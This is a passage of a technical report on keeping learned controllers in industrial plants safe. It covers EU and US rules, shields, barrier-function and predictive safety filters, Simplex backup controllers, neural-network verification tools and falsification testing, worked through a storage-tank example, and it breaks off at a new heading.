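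Trade unions object that workers lose protection in the meantime. Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for ETUC in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, argue that the change leaves AI safeguards for machinery unsettled until August 2028. They say standards can't fill this gap because a standard explains how to meet a legal requirement and can't create one. They also argue that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication.

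They are largely right about duplication. Manufacturers of products in Section A had to meet two sets of requirements, and notified bodies had to show competence in both, so the change simplifies their work. The procedures were not entirely separate, though, because the AI Act makes its requirements part of the assessment under the product law.

Moving machinery out of Section A will not delay protection for workers if the Commission meets its deadline, which weakens the argument about a gap. The high-risk duties for AI in products were not yet in force when machinery moved. They were due in August 2027, and the Digital Omnibus also postponed them to August 2028 for the products that stayed in Section A. The duties for those products will apply automatically on that date, but those for machinery depend on delegated acts that the Commission still has to write, so the unions' demand for a timetable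 and milestones is reasonable.

Ståhl and Romani describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require new machines to record such decisions, but only if the system counts as self-evolving. A braking system with a frozen network might not qualify. Clarifying the term could therefore protect the forklift driver sooner than the delegated acts will.

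Industry representatives also wanted to postpone parts of the Machinery Regulation, which IBF Solutions identifies as the provisions on cybersecurity and self-evolving control systems. ETUC opposed delaying the notified-body assessments, arguing that a delay would create uncertainty and probably lead to machines that break the rules. The July amendment left the January 2027 date unchanged.

### The United States

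In the United States, the closest federal rules concern the plant as a whole. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety management standard applies to sites with more than set quantities of hazardous chemicals or flammable liquids. Employers must analyse the hazards, maintain safety equipment and review changes to the process before making them. The standard has no category for AI, so replacing a PID loop with a learned policy counts as a change to the plant, and a learned trip must meet the same general requirements as a conventional one. The standard also exempts flammable liquids that are stored in unpressurised tanks and kept below their boiling point without refrigeration, so it may not cover a simple petrol tank.

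## Shields, safety filters and backup controllers

The law and the standards do not specify how engineers should keep a policy's mistakes from triggering the trip. Constrained training makes these mistakes rarer, but not rare enough. Engineers can also put a simple mechanism between the policy and the valve to check every command and replace any that could break the operating limit. They can then analyse this mechanism and the plant without analysing the neural network.

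### When the inlet must start to close

The tank's ordinary inlet valve takes 10 seconds to close from fully open. The inflow falls steadily during that time, so if nobody is drawing liquid, the level rises at an average of 1 cm/s, or 0.10 m in total. To keep the level within the operating limit of 1.90 m, the valve must start closing at 1.80 m, which is the enforcement threshold at full inflow.

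A partly open valve closes sooner. Let q be the inflow, expressed as the speed in m/s at which it raises the level, and let r = 0.002 m/s per second be the rate at which q falls while the valve closes. Closing takes q/r seconds at an average speed of q/2, so the level rises by q²/(2r). At half the full inflow this is only 2.5 cm, and the threshold is 1.875 m. If h is the level, the remaining margin is

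b = 1.90 − h − q²/(2r)

While b is zero or more, closing the valve at full speed keeps the level within the limit. Once b is negative, the level will pass 1.90 m unless a customer happens to draw enough liquid. A protective mechanism therefore has to keep the plant in states from which it can still recover, and the methods below differ mainly in how they identify those states.

### Shields

A shield specifies which actions are permitted in each state of the plant. A program computes it before the controller goes into use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from a simplified model with a finite number of states. For each state and action, the model lists every state that could come next. The program treats control as a game in which the controller picks the actions and an opponent picks the worst possible outcomes.

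The program first marks the states that break a rule. It then marks any state in which every available action lets the opponent force the plant into a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the winning region, and in each of them the shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the plant in the region.

Suppose the tank's model divides the level into 2 mm bands and the valve's travel into 10 notches, and the valve can move one notch a second. This gives about 11,000 states. The opponent's most damaging move is to stop all outflow. With the valve fully open, the winning region ends at 1.79 m, 1 cm below the exact threshold, because the model treats each second's inflow as constant at its starting rate. With 1 cm bands the model has 2,200 states, but it rounds every rise up to a whole number of bands, so the region ends at 1.75 m.

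Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, its valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in. The shield, computed from a game with 602 states, prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. It also blocks some commands to close the valve, because the tank could run dry before the valve may reopen. The engineers specified only the rules and the range of flows, and the program computed the threshold.

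A shield can either give the policy a list of permitted actions or correct the action the policy has chosen. Correction also works with a policy that engineers have already trained and frozen. In both cases, Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the plant never breaks the rules and that at least one permitted action always remains. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some plant consistent with the model could then break the rules.

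These proofs assume that the model covers everything the plant can do. If staff fit a larger pump and the level jumps further in a second than the model allows, the shield counts as having won the game, because it only has to work for plants that match the model. It then permits every action, so the surrounding software should shut the inlet when the plant stops matching the model.

### Shields that accept some risk

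A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. If the tank's model included a 1-in-10,000 chance that the valve sticks open, every command to open it could lead to an overflow, so the shield would never allow the valve to open.

Probabilistic shields accept a small risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) calculates this risk with probabilistic model checking, which computes the probability that a model will reach given states. A common version, the δ-shield, compares the lowest risk achievable from the current state with the lowest achievable after the proposed action. It blocks the action if the second risk is more than a set multiple of the first.

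Individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a policy has two opportunities to take a risk. The probability of reaching a bad state is 10% if the policy takes neither, 19% if it takes one and 27.1% if it takes both. With a limit of 20%, the later risk is acceptable only if the policy didn't take the earlier one, but a δ-shield looks only at the current state and so can't take the earlier choice into account.

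Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can guarantee such a limit while permitting every policy that meets it. Suppose the plant goes to one of two states with equal probability, each state offers a fatal action, and the limit is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one state meets the limit. To permit every such policy, the shield must allow the fatal action in both states. But then it also permits a policy that takes the fatal action in both and fails every time. The shield observes only the state the plant reached, so it can't tell these policies apart.

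Heck and colleagues offer several compromises between guaranteeing a risk limit and permitting more actions. Their optimistic shield intervenes only after the risk taken in the current run exceeds the allowance, so it doesn't guarantee that the limit is met overall. Their pessimistic shield guarantees the limit by treating everything it hasn't observed as the worst case, but in tests it permitted the same actions as a classical shield. A more useful method starts with a classical shield and adds decisions from operating logs one at a time, keeping each addition only if the worst policy that the enlarged shield permits still meets the limit. This permits more actions without losing the guarantee, though it can need very large logs.

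The tank doesn't need a probabilistic shield because closing the inlet always works unless the equipment fails. The independent trip covers equipment failures, so engineers can leave them out of the shield's model.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function b(x) is zero or positive in the safe states and negative elsewhere. Once an engineer has found one, the filter limits how fast b can fall as it nears zero, without dividing the plant into bands. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) set out the approach, with cars in mind, in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*.

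*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard definition for a plant whose state x changes at the rate f(x) + B(x)u, where u is the action. The function b is a control barrier function if every state has an available action that satisfies

∇b(x)·(f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α·b(x)

The left side is the rate at which b changes, and α is a positive constant. When b reaches zero, the condition says that b may not fall any further, so a plant that starts in the safe set stays there. The filter solves a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints:

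minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to the condition above and the limits of the actuators

If the policy's action satisfies the condition, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter applies the nearest action that does.

The margin derived for the tank is already a suitable function. Let u be the rate at which the valve changes the inflow, between −r when it closes and r when it opens. With no outflow, the level rises at speed q, so b changes at the rate −q − (q/r)·u. Putting this into the condition gives, whenever the inlet is open,

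u ≤ r·(αb/q − 1)

At b = 0 the right side is −r, which the valve can meet by closing at full speed, so an admissible action exists in every state with b ≥ 0. The quadratic program reduces to applying the smaller of the policy's command and the bound on the right side.

Suppose the inlet is fully open, the level is 1.70 m and α is 0.1 per second. Then b = 1.90 − 1.70 − 0.10 = 0.10 m, and the bound is 0.002 × (0.1 × 0.10 / 0.02 − 1) = −0.001, so the filter closes the valve at half its maximum speed. A smaller α is gentler on the valve but slows filling earlier. With α = 0.1, the filter starts closing a fully open valve at 1.60 m, whereas with α = 1 it would start at 1.78 m and close the valve much more sharply.

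The filter as written also closes the inlet when customers are drawing liquid as fast as the pump delivers it. With a flow meter on the outlet, engineers could add the measured outflow to the allowance, giving u ≤ r·((αb + d)/q − 1), where d is the outflow in m/s. The margin b would still cover a sudden stop in demand. The meter would add another source of error, and if it read too high, the filter would keep the inlet open too long.

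The condition also needs adjusting if the computer checks it only once a second. With the inlet shut, q is zero and the condition places no limit on the valve, even at 1.90 m. The valve could then open for a full second and raise the level by 2 mm before closing again. Schoellig and colleagues give a version that predicts b at the next step and limits how much it may fall by then.

Finding b is the hard part for most plants. Schoellig and colleagues note that it is generally difficult when the dynamics are nonlinear, and that the resulting safe set is usually smaller than it could be. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead computes nearly the largest possible safe set on a grid, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The tank has only two state variables, and the stopping distance gives the largest safe set directly.

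### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter also needs a known safe set, but that set can be small. At every step, the filter searches for a plan that carries out the policy's command and still brings the plant to the safe set while staying within the limits. For the tank, the safe set can be all states with the inlet shut and the level at or below 1.90 m.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, formulate the safety filter as a version of model predictive control. The filter uses the policy's command and the measured state to compute a sequence of actions u₀ to u_N₋₁ that minimises ‖u₀ − u_policy‖. The sequence must follow the plant's model, respect every limit throughout and end in the safe set after N steps. The filter applies only u₀ and then plans again.

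Suppose the level is 1.79 m, the inlet valve is fully open, and the policy proposes leaving it open for another second. The level would reach 1.81 m in that second and then rise to 1.91 m while the valve closed, so no valid plan starts with that command. The smallest correction is to close the valve at about half speed for that second, after which it has to close at full speed.

The filter also stores its last valid plan. If it finds no new plan at the next step, it follows the old one, which here means the valve keeps closing. At the end of the plan, a simple controller takes over and keeps the plant in the safe set. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on finding a new plan at every step.

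The number of steps affects performance. A fully open valve takes 10 seconds to close, so a plan with a five-second horizon can end with the inlet shut only if the valve starts no more than half open. The filter would therefore never let the policy open it further. A longer horizon removes that restriction but takes more computing.

The basic version assumes a perfect model in the region where the plant operates. For an uncertain model, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits for later steps so that the real plant stays within the original limits with a chosen probability. If the error in the tank's predicted level could grow by 2 mm a second, a ten-second plan would have to end no higher than 1.88 m. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested their filter on a simulated pendulum, which is very different from an industrial plant, but later work has used large machines.

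### A filter on a wheeled loader

*A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (Roullier, Chevet and colleagues, November 2026) reports putting a predictive filter on a 23.2-tonne Caterpillar loader. The loader had only satellite positioning, a steering-angle sensor and a motion sensor, so the controller had no readings of the engaged gear or the hydraulic pressures. The researchers recorded the loader's behaviour, trained a neural network to imitate it, and trained a speed policy entirely on that imitation.

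The speed policy ran on the real loader without further training. When the speed command rose and fell in a wave, the policy lagged it by about 1.3 seconds, compared with 3.8 seconds for a PID controller. In a production cycle, the policy's typical speed error was 0.51 m/s, against 0.57 to 0.71 m/s for three PID controllers. Two of the PID controllers had errors fairly close to the policy's, but their engine commands were much less smooth.

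A second, higher-level learned policy proposed a speed and steering angle four times a second to follow a given path. The filter checked these proposals by planning 15 steps, or 3.75 seconds, ahead. The speed policy made the machine's response simple enough to describe with a few equations, so the filter didn't need a detailed model of the engine and gearbox. Every plan had to end with enough room to stop before any obstacle. The researchers added a safety margin equal to the largest gap between predicted and measured positions in their recordings.

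Their proof uses the stored-plan argument. The loader starts in a state from which it can stop safely. At each step the filter either finds a new plan that ends in such a state or continues the old one, so a safe plan always exists. The proof holds as long as the model's error stays within the margin, but the margin is based on the largest error in a set of recordings, and wet ground or worn brakes could cause larger errors.

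A simulation study compared three ways of measuring how far a safety filter's correction departs from the proposed commands. The single-step filter compares only the next command, as in the basic formulation. The multi-step filter compares all the commands in the plan, and the study's enhanced version also steers the machine back towards its intended path.

| | Single-step | Multi-step | Enhanced |
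|---|---|---|---|
| Time to complete the path | Never completed it | 177 s | 137 s |
| Average distance from where it should have been | 1.65 m, in the first 27 s | 3.60 m | 1.49 m |
| Smallest clearance | 0.17 m | 1.59 m | 1.08 m |

The single-step filter avoided a collision but was useless for production, because its commands started switching rapidly back and forth in front of the first obstacle and the machine never got past it.

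The researchers tested the enhanced filter on the real loader with a path deliberately drawn only 0.75 m from the walls of a corridor. The machine is about 3 m wide, so following that path exactly would have driven its side into the wall. The filter kept the side about 0.5 m from the wall and then returned the loader to the path. This is good evidence that the filter can correct a dangerous command on real equipment, but it comes from one production cycle with known walls.

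The filter should have sent a command every 0.25 seconds, but the average interval was 0.28 seconds and the longest was 0.59. The longest interval occurred at the end of the run, while the loader was moving slowly. At full speed, a delay that long could have mattered because the stopping distance allowed for only 0.25 seconds of delay.

### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture replaces the whole controller instead of correcting individual commands. A monitor calculates a safety margin for the policy's proposed action. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that uses the policy's action if the margin exceeds a minimum and a safe backup controller's action otherwise.

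For the tank, the margin can again be b, and the backup closes the inlet. If the monitor runs once a second, the policy could reduce b by almost 0.04 m between checks by opening the valve further. The backup should therefore take over when b falls to 0.04 m, which at full inflow is a level of 1.76 m. The guarantee holds even if the policy is completely wrong, provided the backup keeps the plant safe from every state in which it can take over.

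In *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions*, Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues (2022) tested a similar arrangement with ABB. They used a simulated energy plant with wind and solar power, a gas boiler, a heat pump and storage. When the policy's action would have broken a known constraint, a set of fixed rules supplied the action instead. The training program also recorded the rejected action with a penalty.

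With this protection, the untrained policy achieved 94.6% of the performance that an unprotected policy reached after training, whereas it achieved 35.5% without protection. After training, the protected policy reached 102.9%, so the backup didn't reduce performance and may have helped the policy learn. The fixed rules probably accounted for much of the good start. The method also needs constraints that include the stopping distance, because a check that the tank's level is below 1.90 m would allow full inflow at 1.89 m.

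The design also needs a rule for returning control to the policy. If the policy resumed control as soon as b rose above 0.04 m, it could immediately cause another switch. A common remedy is to wait until the level falls further, for instance to 1.60 m, so that the valve doesn't keep opening and closing.

In *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL*, Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila (2026) had a frozen policy drive a mobile robot to a goal. Their monitor detects a bad action only after it has happened, when the robot may already have lost progress toward the goal. If the backup controller returns control to the policy too early, the two can keep switching without the robot getting any closer.

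Heydari Shahna and colleagues measure a robot's distance from the goal with a number V that also accounts for speed and direction. They call the increase in V caused by the last bad action a debt. The policy regains control only after the backup has reduced V by more than the largest possible debt. If the largest debt is 2 and the backup must reduce V by 3, each full cycle reduces V by at least 1. A robot that starts at V = 50 then needs the backup at most 51 times before it reaches the goal.

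In 20 matched simulations, the robot reached the goal every time with this rule and 18 times without it. The policy alone and the backup alone also each succeeded in all 20. The simulations therefore show that the rule can prevent some failures caused by switching, but not that adding Simplex improved the robot's performance.

The researchers then ran 24 trials with a 6,000 kg robot on asphalt and soft ground, with the monitor checking every 50 milliseconds. The backup took control eight times, and each time the policy later regained it under the debt rule. With only eight takeovers, the failure rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Heydari Shahna and colleagues also didn't verify that the real robot meets the conditions of their theorem, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't yet apply to that robot.

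### Errors in the model and the measurements

Protecting the tank depends on knowing the level, the inflow and the valve's closing time. The effect of an error in any of these is easy to calculate for a filter that starts closing the inlet at a measured level of 1.80 m.

| Error | Highest level if the trip didn't act |
|---|---|
| None | 1.90 m |
| A new pump delivers a quarter more, but the filter assumes the old flow | 1.925 m |
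| The gauge reads 3 cm low | 1.93 m |
| The command reaches the valve one second late | 1.92 m |
| Wear increases the valve's closing time to 15 s | 1.95 m |
| The liquid is 10% less dense and the gauge measures pressure | Overflow |

With the lighter liquid, a full tank reads 1.80 m, so the filter would not start closing the inlet until the tank overflowed. A better filter would still use the same wrong reading, so the trip needs a different kind of gauge.

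Small errors can also add up. The larger pump, the low reading and the one-second delay would together raise the level to 1.98 m, above the trip level of 1.95 m. To tolerate all three, the filter would have to start closing the inlet at 1.72 m, which would make another 8 cm of the tank unusable at full inflow. Engineers can reduce this loss by measuring the flow and the closing time on the real plant. A runtime monitor can check whether those values have changed, and adaptive shields can update them.

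### No admissible action

If an error or a sudden disturbance makes b negative, even closing the valve at full speed won't satisfy the barrier condition, so the quadratic program has no solution. Software that then keeps the last command could leave the inlet fully open. Engineers must therefore specify a fallback, which for the tank should be to close the valve as fast as possible.

Safety and actuator limits can also conflict before anything goes wrong, leaving no permitted action. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study such cases in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. Suppose maintenance staff halve the valve's closing speed to avoid pressure surges in the pipe, without updating the filter. Close to the safety limit, the filter would require faster closing than the actuator now allows. Mousavi and colleagues give tests that engineers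 can run in advance to find such conflicts, but only for linear plants.

One remedy is to let the filter exceed a limit but penalise the violation. Schoellig and colleagues describe soft constraints, which add the size of the violation, multiplied by a large penalty, to the quantity the filter minimises. In suitable problems, a large enough penalty ensures that the filter breaks a limit only if it has no alternative. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) uses soft constraints to bring a plant back to states from which the original filter works again. For the tank, this has the same effect as closing the valve. It is more useful in plants where the right recovery action isn't obvious.

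### A backup that is unsafe

Closing the inlet is a good backup for the storage tank, but not for every tank. If the tank supplied cooling water to a reactor, closing its inlet would prevent a spill but eventually cut off the reactor's cooling. The backup would also have to keep the tank above a minimum level, or have a second source of water.

Stopping an industrial robot partway through an action can also create a hazard (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026, *Physical AI Safety*). An arm that stops while holding a heavy part over a walkway may be more dangerous than one that finishes putting it down. Gill-Lakhowal recommends defining approved ways to end each action, then withdrawing the controller's authority at random points in tests and checking what happens. This would be a good test of any backup controller, because the switch to it can happen at an inconvenient moment.

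### Chattering and lost performance

A filter that intervenes sharply at the last moment can make the plant chatter, as the single-step filter did on the loader. On the tank, repeated opening and closing would wear the valve. A worn valve may close more slowly, which makes the model wrong and the filter less safe. A separate level for returning control, limits on how fast commands can change, and a smaller α all reduce chattering.

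A filter can also keep a plant safe but stop it from working properly. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) shows that adding a filter to a controller that works well alone can create new resting points away from the target, endless cycles or states that grow without bound. These behaviors don't necessarily violate safety constraints, but they can stop production, which is still a failure. Engineers therefore have to test the policy and the filter together for performance as well as safety.

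### Policies that depend on the filter

Using a filter during training prevents accidents, but the policy may never learn to avoid dangerous actions. Alshiekh and colleagues explain that if the shield replaces a bad command and the training program credits the result to that command, training does not discourage the policy from giving it again. For example, the policy may command full inflow at 1.89 m every time because the shield always closes the valve.

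Designers can penalize the policy during training for each command that the shield replaces. This discourages bad commands but doesn't guarantee that the trained policy won't issue them. With or without the penalty, the shield has to stay on after training. Staff who switch off the shield for maintenance should also switch off the policy.

Cao and colleagues describe a related problem for training methods that adjust the policy by calculating how its actions affect the result. When a backup takes over, the result no longer depends on what the policy proposed, so the training program gets little information about how to improve the policy. Many different bad commands also lead to the same backup action, so the training program rates them as equally good.

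Cao and colleagues propose a gradual handover. The plant receives (1 − λ)·a_policy + λ·a_backup, where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the safety margin shrinks. On the tank, the valve would start closing a little at, say, 1.60 m and follow the backup completely near the threshold. The policy's commands still affect the outcome during the handover, so training can continue. They tested this in simulations and on a real cart that balances a pole. A blend of a dangerous action and a safe one may still be dangerous, so the method still needs a point at which the backup takes over completely.

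An owner can measure how much a policy depends on the filter by counting how often the filter intervenes. A policy that needs correcting ten times a day might never trip the tank while the filter works, but could cause a trip within hours if the filter fails. If the policy rarely needs correcting, staff have more time to notice and repair a failed filter.

### Comparing the mechanisms

For a plant as simple as the tank, all these mechanisms lead to nearly the same threshold. They differ much more on larger plants.

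| | Shield | Barrier filter | Predictive filter | Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model needed | Finite, covering everything the plant can do | Equations for the plant and a barrier function | Accurate over the whole plan, with a bound on its error | The plant under the backup, and one step under any action |
| Computing before use | Heavy, and grows quickly with each variable | Little, once someone has found the function | Moderate | Moderate, to find where the backup works |
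| Computing in operation | Looking up a table | A small optimisation, sometimes one formula | A large optimisation at every step | One comparison |
| Performance lost | More with a coarser model | More with a smaller α | Often least, if the horizon is long | All of the policy's benefit while the backup runs |
| Ease of certification | Good for small plants | Good if the formula is explicit | Difficult | Best if the backup is simple |

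A safety-rated programmable controller is an industrial computer whose hardware and basic functions are already certified for use in safety functions. It runs short programs in a fixed cycle, so engineers can determine its longest possible response time. Simplex suits it well because the tank's monitor needs only a square, a division, two subtractions and a comparison. The shield can run there too, as a table with one level limit for each valve position and command, and an assessor could check every entry by hand.

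A barrier filter is equally suitable if engineers can replace the optimisation with a formula, as on the tank. Mousavi and colleagues derive such formulas for a class of linear plants. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) designed the filter in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* specifically for industrial needs, including predictable computing time and a single setting for how strongly the filter intervenes. They also offer a learned approximation for very fast processes, but the safety guarantee applies only to the exact filter.

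A full predictive filter is a poor fit because, on a nonlinear plant, it has to solve a difficult optimisation problem whose computing time can vary. An assessor would also have to examine the solver as well as the model. Model predictive shielding, a simpler related method, avoids the optimisation. It simulates a fixed backup controller from the next state and blocks the policy's command if the simulated plant breaks a limit. For the tank, this means repeating the same short calculation about ten times, which a safety-rated controller could do.

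Owners can also combine these mechanisms. A predictive or barrier filter on an ordinary computer can make smooth corrections early, and a Simplex switch on a safety-rated controller can take over if the filter fails. The switch needs its own sensor to detect a faulty reading.

Such a mechanism also gives the owner a better argument for the assumed demand rate. In the worst case, the policy always heads for the limit, and every dangerous failure of the filtered control loop causes a demand on the trip. To keep demands to 0.1 a year, the loop could then have at most 0.1 / 8,760 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which is just within what IEC 61511 allows an owner to assume for ordinary control. The owner would have to justify this figure for a gauge, a valve, a computer and a short formula, but not for the neural network.

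## Verifying and testing the policy before it runs the plant

A safety filter stops a bad policy from breaking the operating limit but doesn't make the policy good, so owners also want evidence about the policy itself before it runs the plant. Some of this evidence can be mathematical proof, but most has to come from tests.

### Proving a property of a network

A test shows what a network does for one set of readings. A verification tool checks an input-output property, which states that the output stays within given limits for every reading in a given range. For the tank, a useful property is that the policy never opens the inlet further while the level is between 1.80 and 1.90 m.

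A tiny policy is enough to show how the proof works. Let x be the position of the level within that range, from 0 at 1.80 m to 1 at 1.90 m. Let y be the speed at which the policy moves the valve, with negative values closing it. The network has two neurons, and each outputs zero when its sum is negative:

n₁ = max(0, x)

n₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)

y = n₁ − 2n₂ − 0.7

Bound propagation carries the whole range of x through the network, layer by layer. Its simplest form uses intervals. If x is between 0 and 1, then n₁ is between 0 and 1 and n₂ is between 0 and 0.5. The largest y these intervals allow is 1 − 2·0 − 0.7 = 0.3, which would open the valve, so the intervals don't prove the property. But no level produces this output, because n₁ reaches 1 only at 1.90 m and n₂ is 0 only up to 1.85 m. The interval calculation ignores that both neurons depend on the same level.

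Linear bounds preserve that dependence. In this range, n₁ equals x and n₂ is at least half of (x − 0.5). Therefore y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) − 0.7 = −0.2, which proves that the policy always closes the valve. The bound on n₂ would also be valid with any other factor between 0 and 1 in place of one half, and the leading tools search for the factor that gives the tightest bound.

When the best linear bound is still too loose, branch-and-bound splits the problem into smaller cases, such as n₂ off and n₂ on. When n₂ is off, x is at most 0.5 and y = x − 0.7. When n₂ is on, x is at least 0.5 and y = 0.3 − x. Both cases give y ≤ −0.2. The tool keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a real counterexample or run out of time. With 50 undecided neurons there could be 2⁵⁰ cases. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the general problem is NP-complete,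 so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network.

### What the tools can handle

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) tested 13 tools on a shared set of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. On several problems about an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 neurons, it needed about two seconds. When researchers first posed those problems, solving one took from seconds to days.

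| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated quadcopter under a learned controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Power flows in an electricity grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 68 of 69 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

The last row makes verification look easier than it is. Each image problem concerns small changes to a single picture, sometimes to a single pixel, so most neurons behave the same way across all of them. A proof about a policy must cover every level and flow the tank might have, which is a much larger region. One set of competition problems requires proofs over a whole state space, but its control tasks have only two to six state variables and its networks at most about 4,000 parameters.

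The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample for the tool in fourth place, and one for the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. The organisers want each tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, an owner could run two unrelated tools and investigate any disagreement.

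Rounding can also cause errors, because many tools reason about exact numbers while the plant's computer rounds after every operation. An engineer can allow for this by proving a stricter bound, such as y ≤ −0.01 instead of y ≤ 0. Some computers store a network's weights with fewer digits to save memory, and the engineer then has to verify the reduced-precision version. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists specialised tools for such networks, as well as general software verifiers that developers have applied to neural networks.

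### Proving that the plant stays safe

Closing the valve at every level above 1.80 m doesn't guarantee that the tank stays below 1.90 m, because the valve might close too slowly. Closed-loop reachability analysis can check this by combining the network with a model of the plant. It starts with a set of possible states, such as all levels between 1.00 and 1.10 m. It bounds the commands the policy could give in those states, then encloses every state the plant could reach by the next control step. This enclosure becomes the starting set for the following step. If no enclosure touches the forbidden region, the plant is safe for the period covered, provided the model is right.

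The enclosures tend to grow even when the real plant is settling. Suppose the level starts within 1 cm of the set point and the policy corrects half the error at every step. A tool that uses intervals and treats the error and the correction as independent has to allow for a 1 cm error and a 0.5 cm correction in the same direction, so the enclosure grows to 1.5 cm either side of the set point. After ten steps, the enclosure reaches 58 cm either side, while the true error is at most 0.001 cm.

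Better tools track how the command depends on the state, which removes most of this growth. Some remains because the tools approximate both the neurons and the plant's equations, and the approximation error carries over from each step to the next. The tools can also split the starting set into smaller boxes, but the number of boxes multiplies with every variable they split.

Sasaki and colleagues report how four tools performed on 12 systems in the 2026 round of ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for verifying control systems.

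| System | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 s | All four tools found a proof, in 0.1 to 3 s |
| Quadcopter reaching a height | 12 | 5 s | One tool needed 33 s and another 58 minutes; a third found a proof only for 1% of each starting range |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 10 s | One proof, in 227 s, after shrinking each starting range to 40% |
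| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No proof for the full starting set; one proof, in 7 s, after halving the range of starting speeds |

The tool that needed 58 minutes for the quadcopter split the starting set into 1,024 boxes. The cart is difficult because its controller acts 50 times a second, so a proof about ten seconds of motion has to cover 500 control steps. The docking controller, trained by reinforcement learning, seemed stable in simulation, but one tool's enclosure "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to a nonlinear speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft.

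How a policy is trained can make it easier to verify. The competition included two controllers for a robot avoiding an obstacle, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other trained on whole sets of states. The same tool verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds. An owner who wants a proof should therefore plan for it before training starts.

The competition's controllers had at most a thousand neurons, 12 inputs and 9 outputs. Industrial policies can be larger. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated papermaking machine with 18 sensors and 3 actuators, and the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant with 52 measured variables and 12 that a controller can adjust. A policy for that plant with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, as in the docking controller, would have about 82,000 parameters.

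A network of that size is well within the sizes covered by VNN-COMP, so the main obstacles are the number of inputs and the plant model. Splitting the range of each of the 52 measurements in half would give 2⁵² boxes, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵. Closed-loop tools also need equations for the plant, and many industrial simulators can run a scenario but don't provide equations in a usable form.

The tank is small enough for a proof, but these proofs cover only seconds of operation, and a plant runs for years. Engineers can avoid the growing enclosures by proving that a set of states is invariant, meaning that any control step that starts in the set also ends in it. The same argument then applies to every later step. A natural choice is the set of states from which closing the valve still keeps the level within 1.90 m. If a tool could prove that this set is invariant under the policy, the filter would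 never have to act while the plant matched its model. Installing a larger pump or retraining the policy would invalidate the proof.

### Searching for failures

Most industrial policies are too complicated for a complete proof, so engineers run them in a simulator and look for failures. Random scenarios are an inefficient way to find them. The tank might be in most danger when all customers stop drawing while the level is at 1.79 m and the inlet is fully open, and thousands of ordinary simulated days might not include that combination.

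Falsification directs the search towards such moments. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) report on the ARCH-COMP category in which tools look for inputs that break a requirement with a time limit. Many methods use a robustness score, which measures how close a run came to breaking the requirement. For the tank, the score is 1.90 m minus the highest level in the run. A run that peaks at 1.88 m scores 0.02, and a negative score means the level exceeded the limit. An optimiser varies the customers' behaviour, the starting level and the sensor errors to lower the score.

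If the simulator is slow, engineers can search a faster approximation of it for failures. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes a method that learns such an approximation from data, then checks each failure by replaying it on the original system. The method uses failures that don't recur there to help correct the approximation.

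A single well-chosen simulation can be enough to show that a controller violates its requirement. One ARCH-COMP tool did this for a double pendulum's controller by simulating it from one starting state, with every angle and speed at its maximum. A search that finds no violation is much weaker evidence that the controller meets the requirement, because the optimiser may have missed the region where violations occur or the simulator may leave out the fault that causes them.

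### Testing the real computer and the live plant

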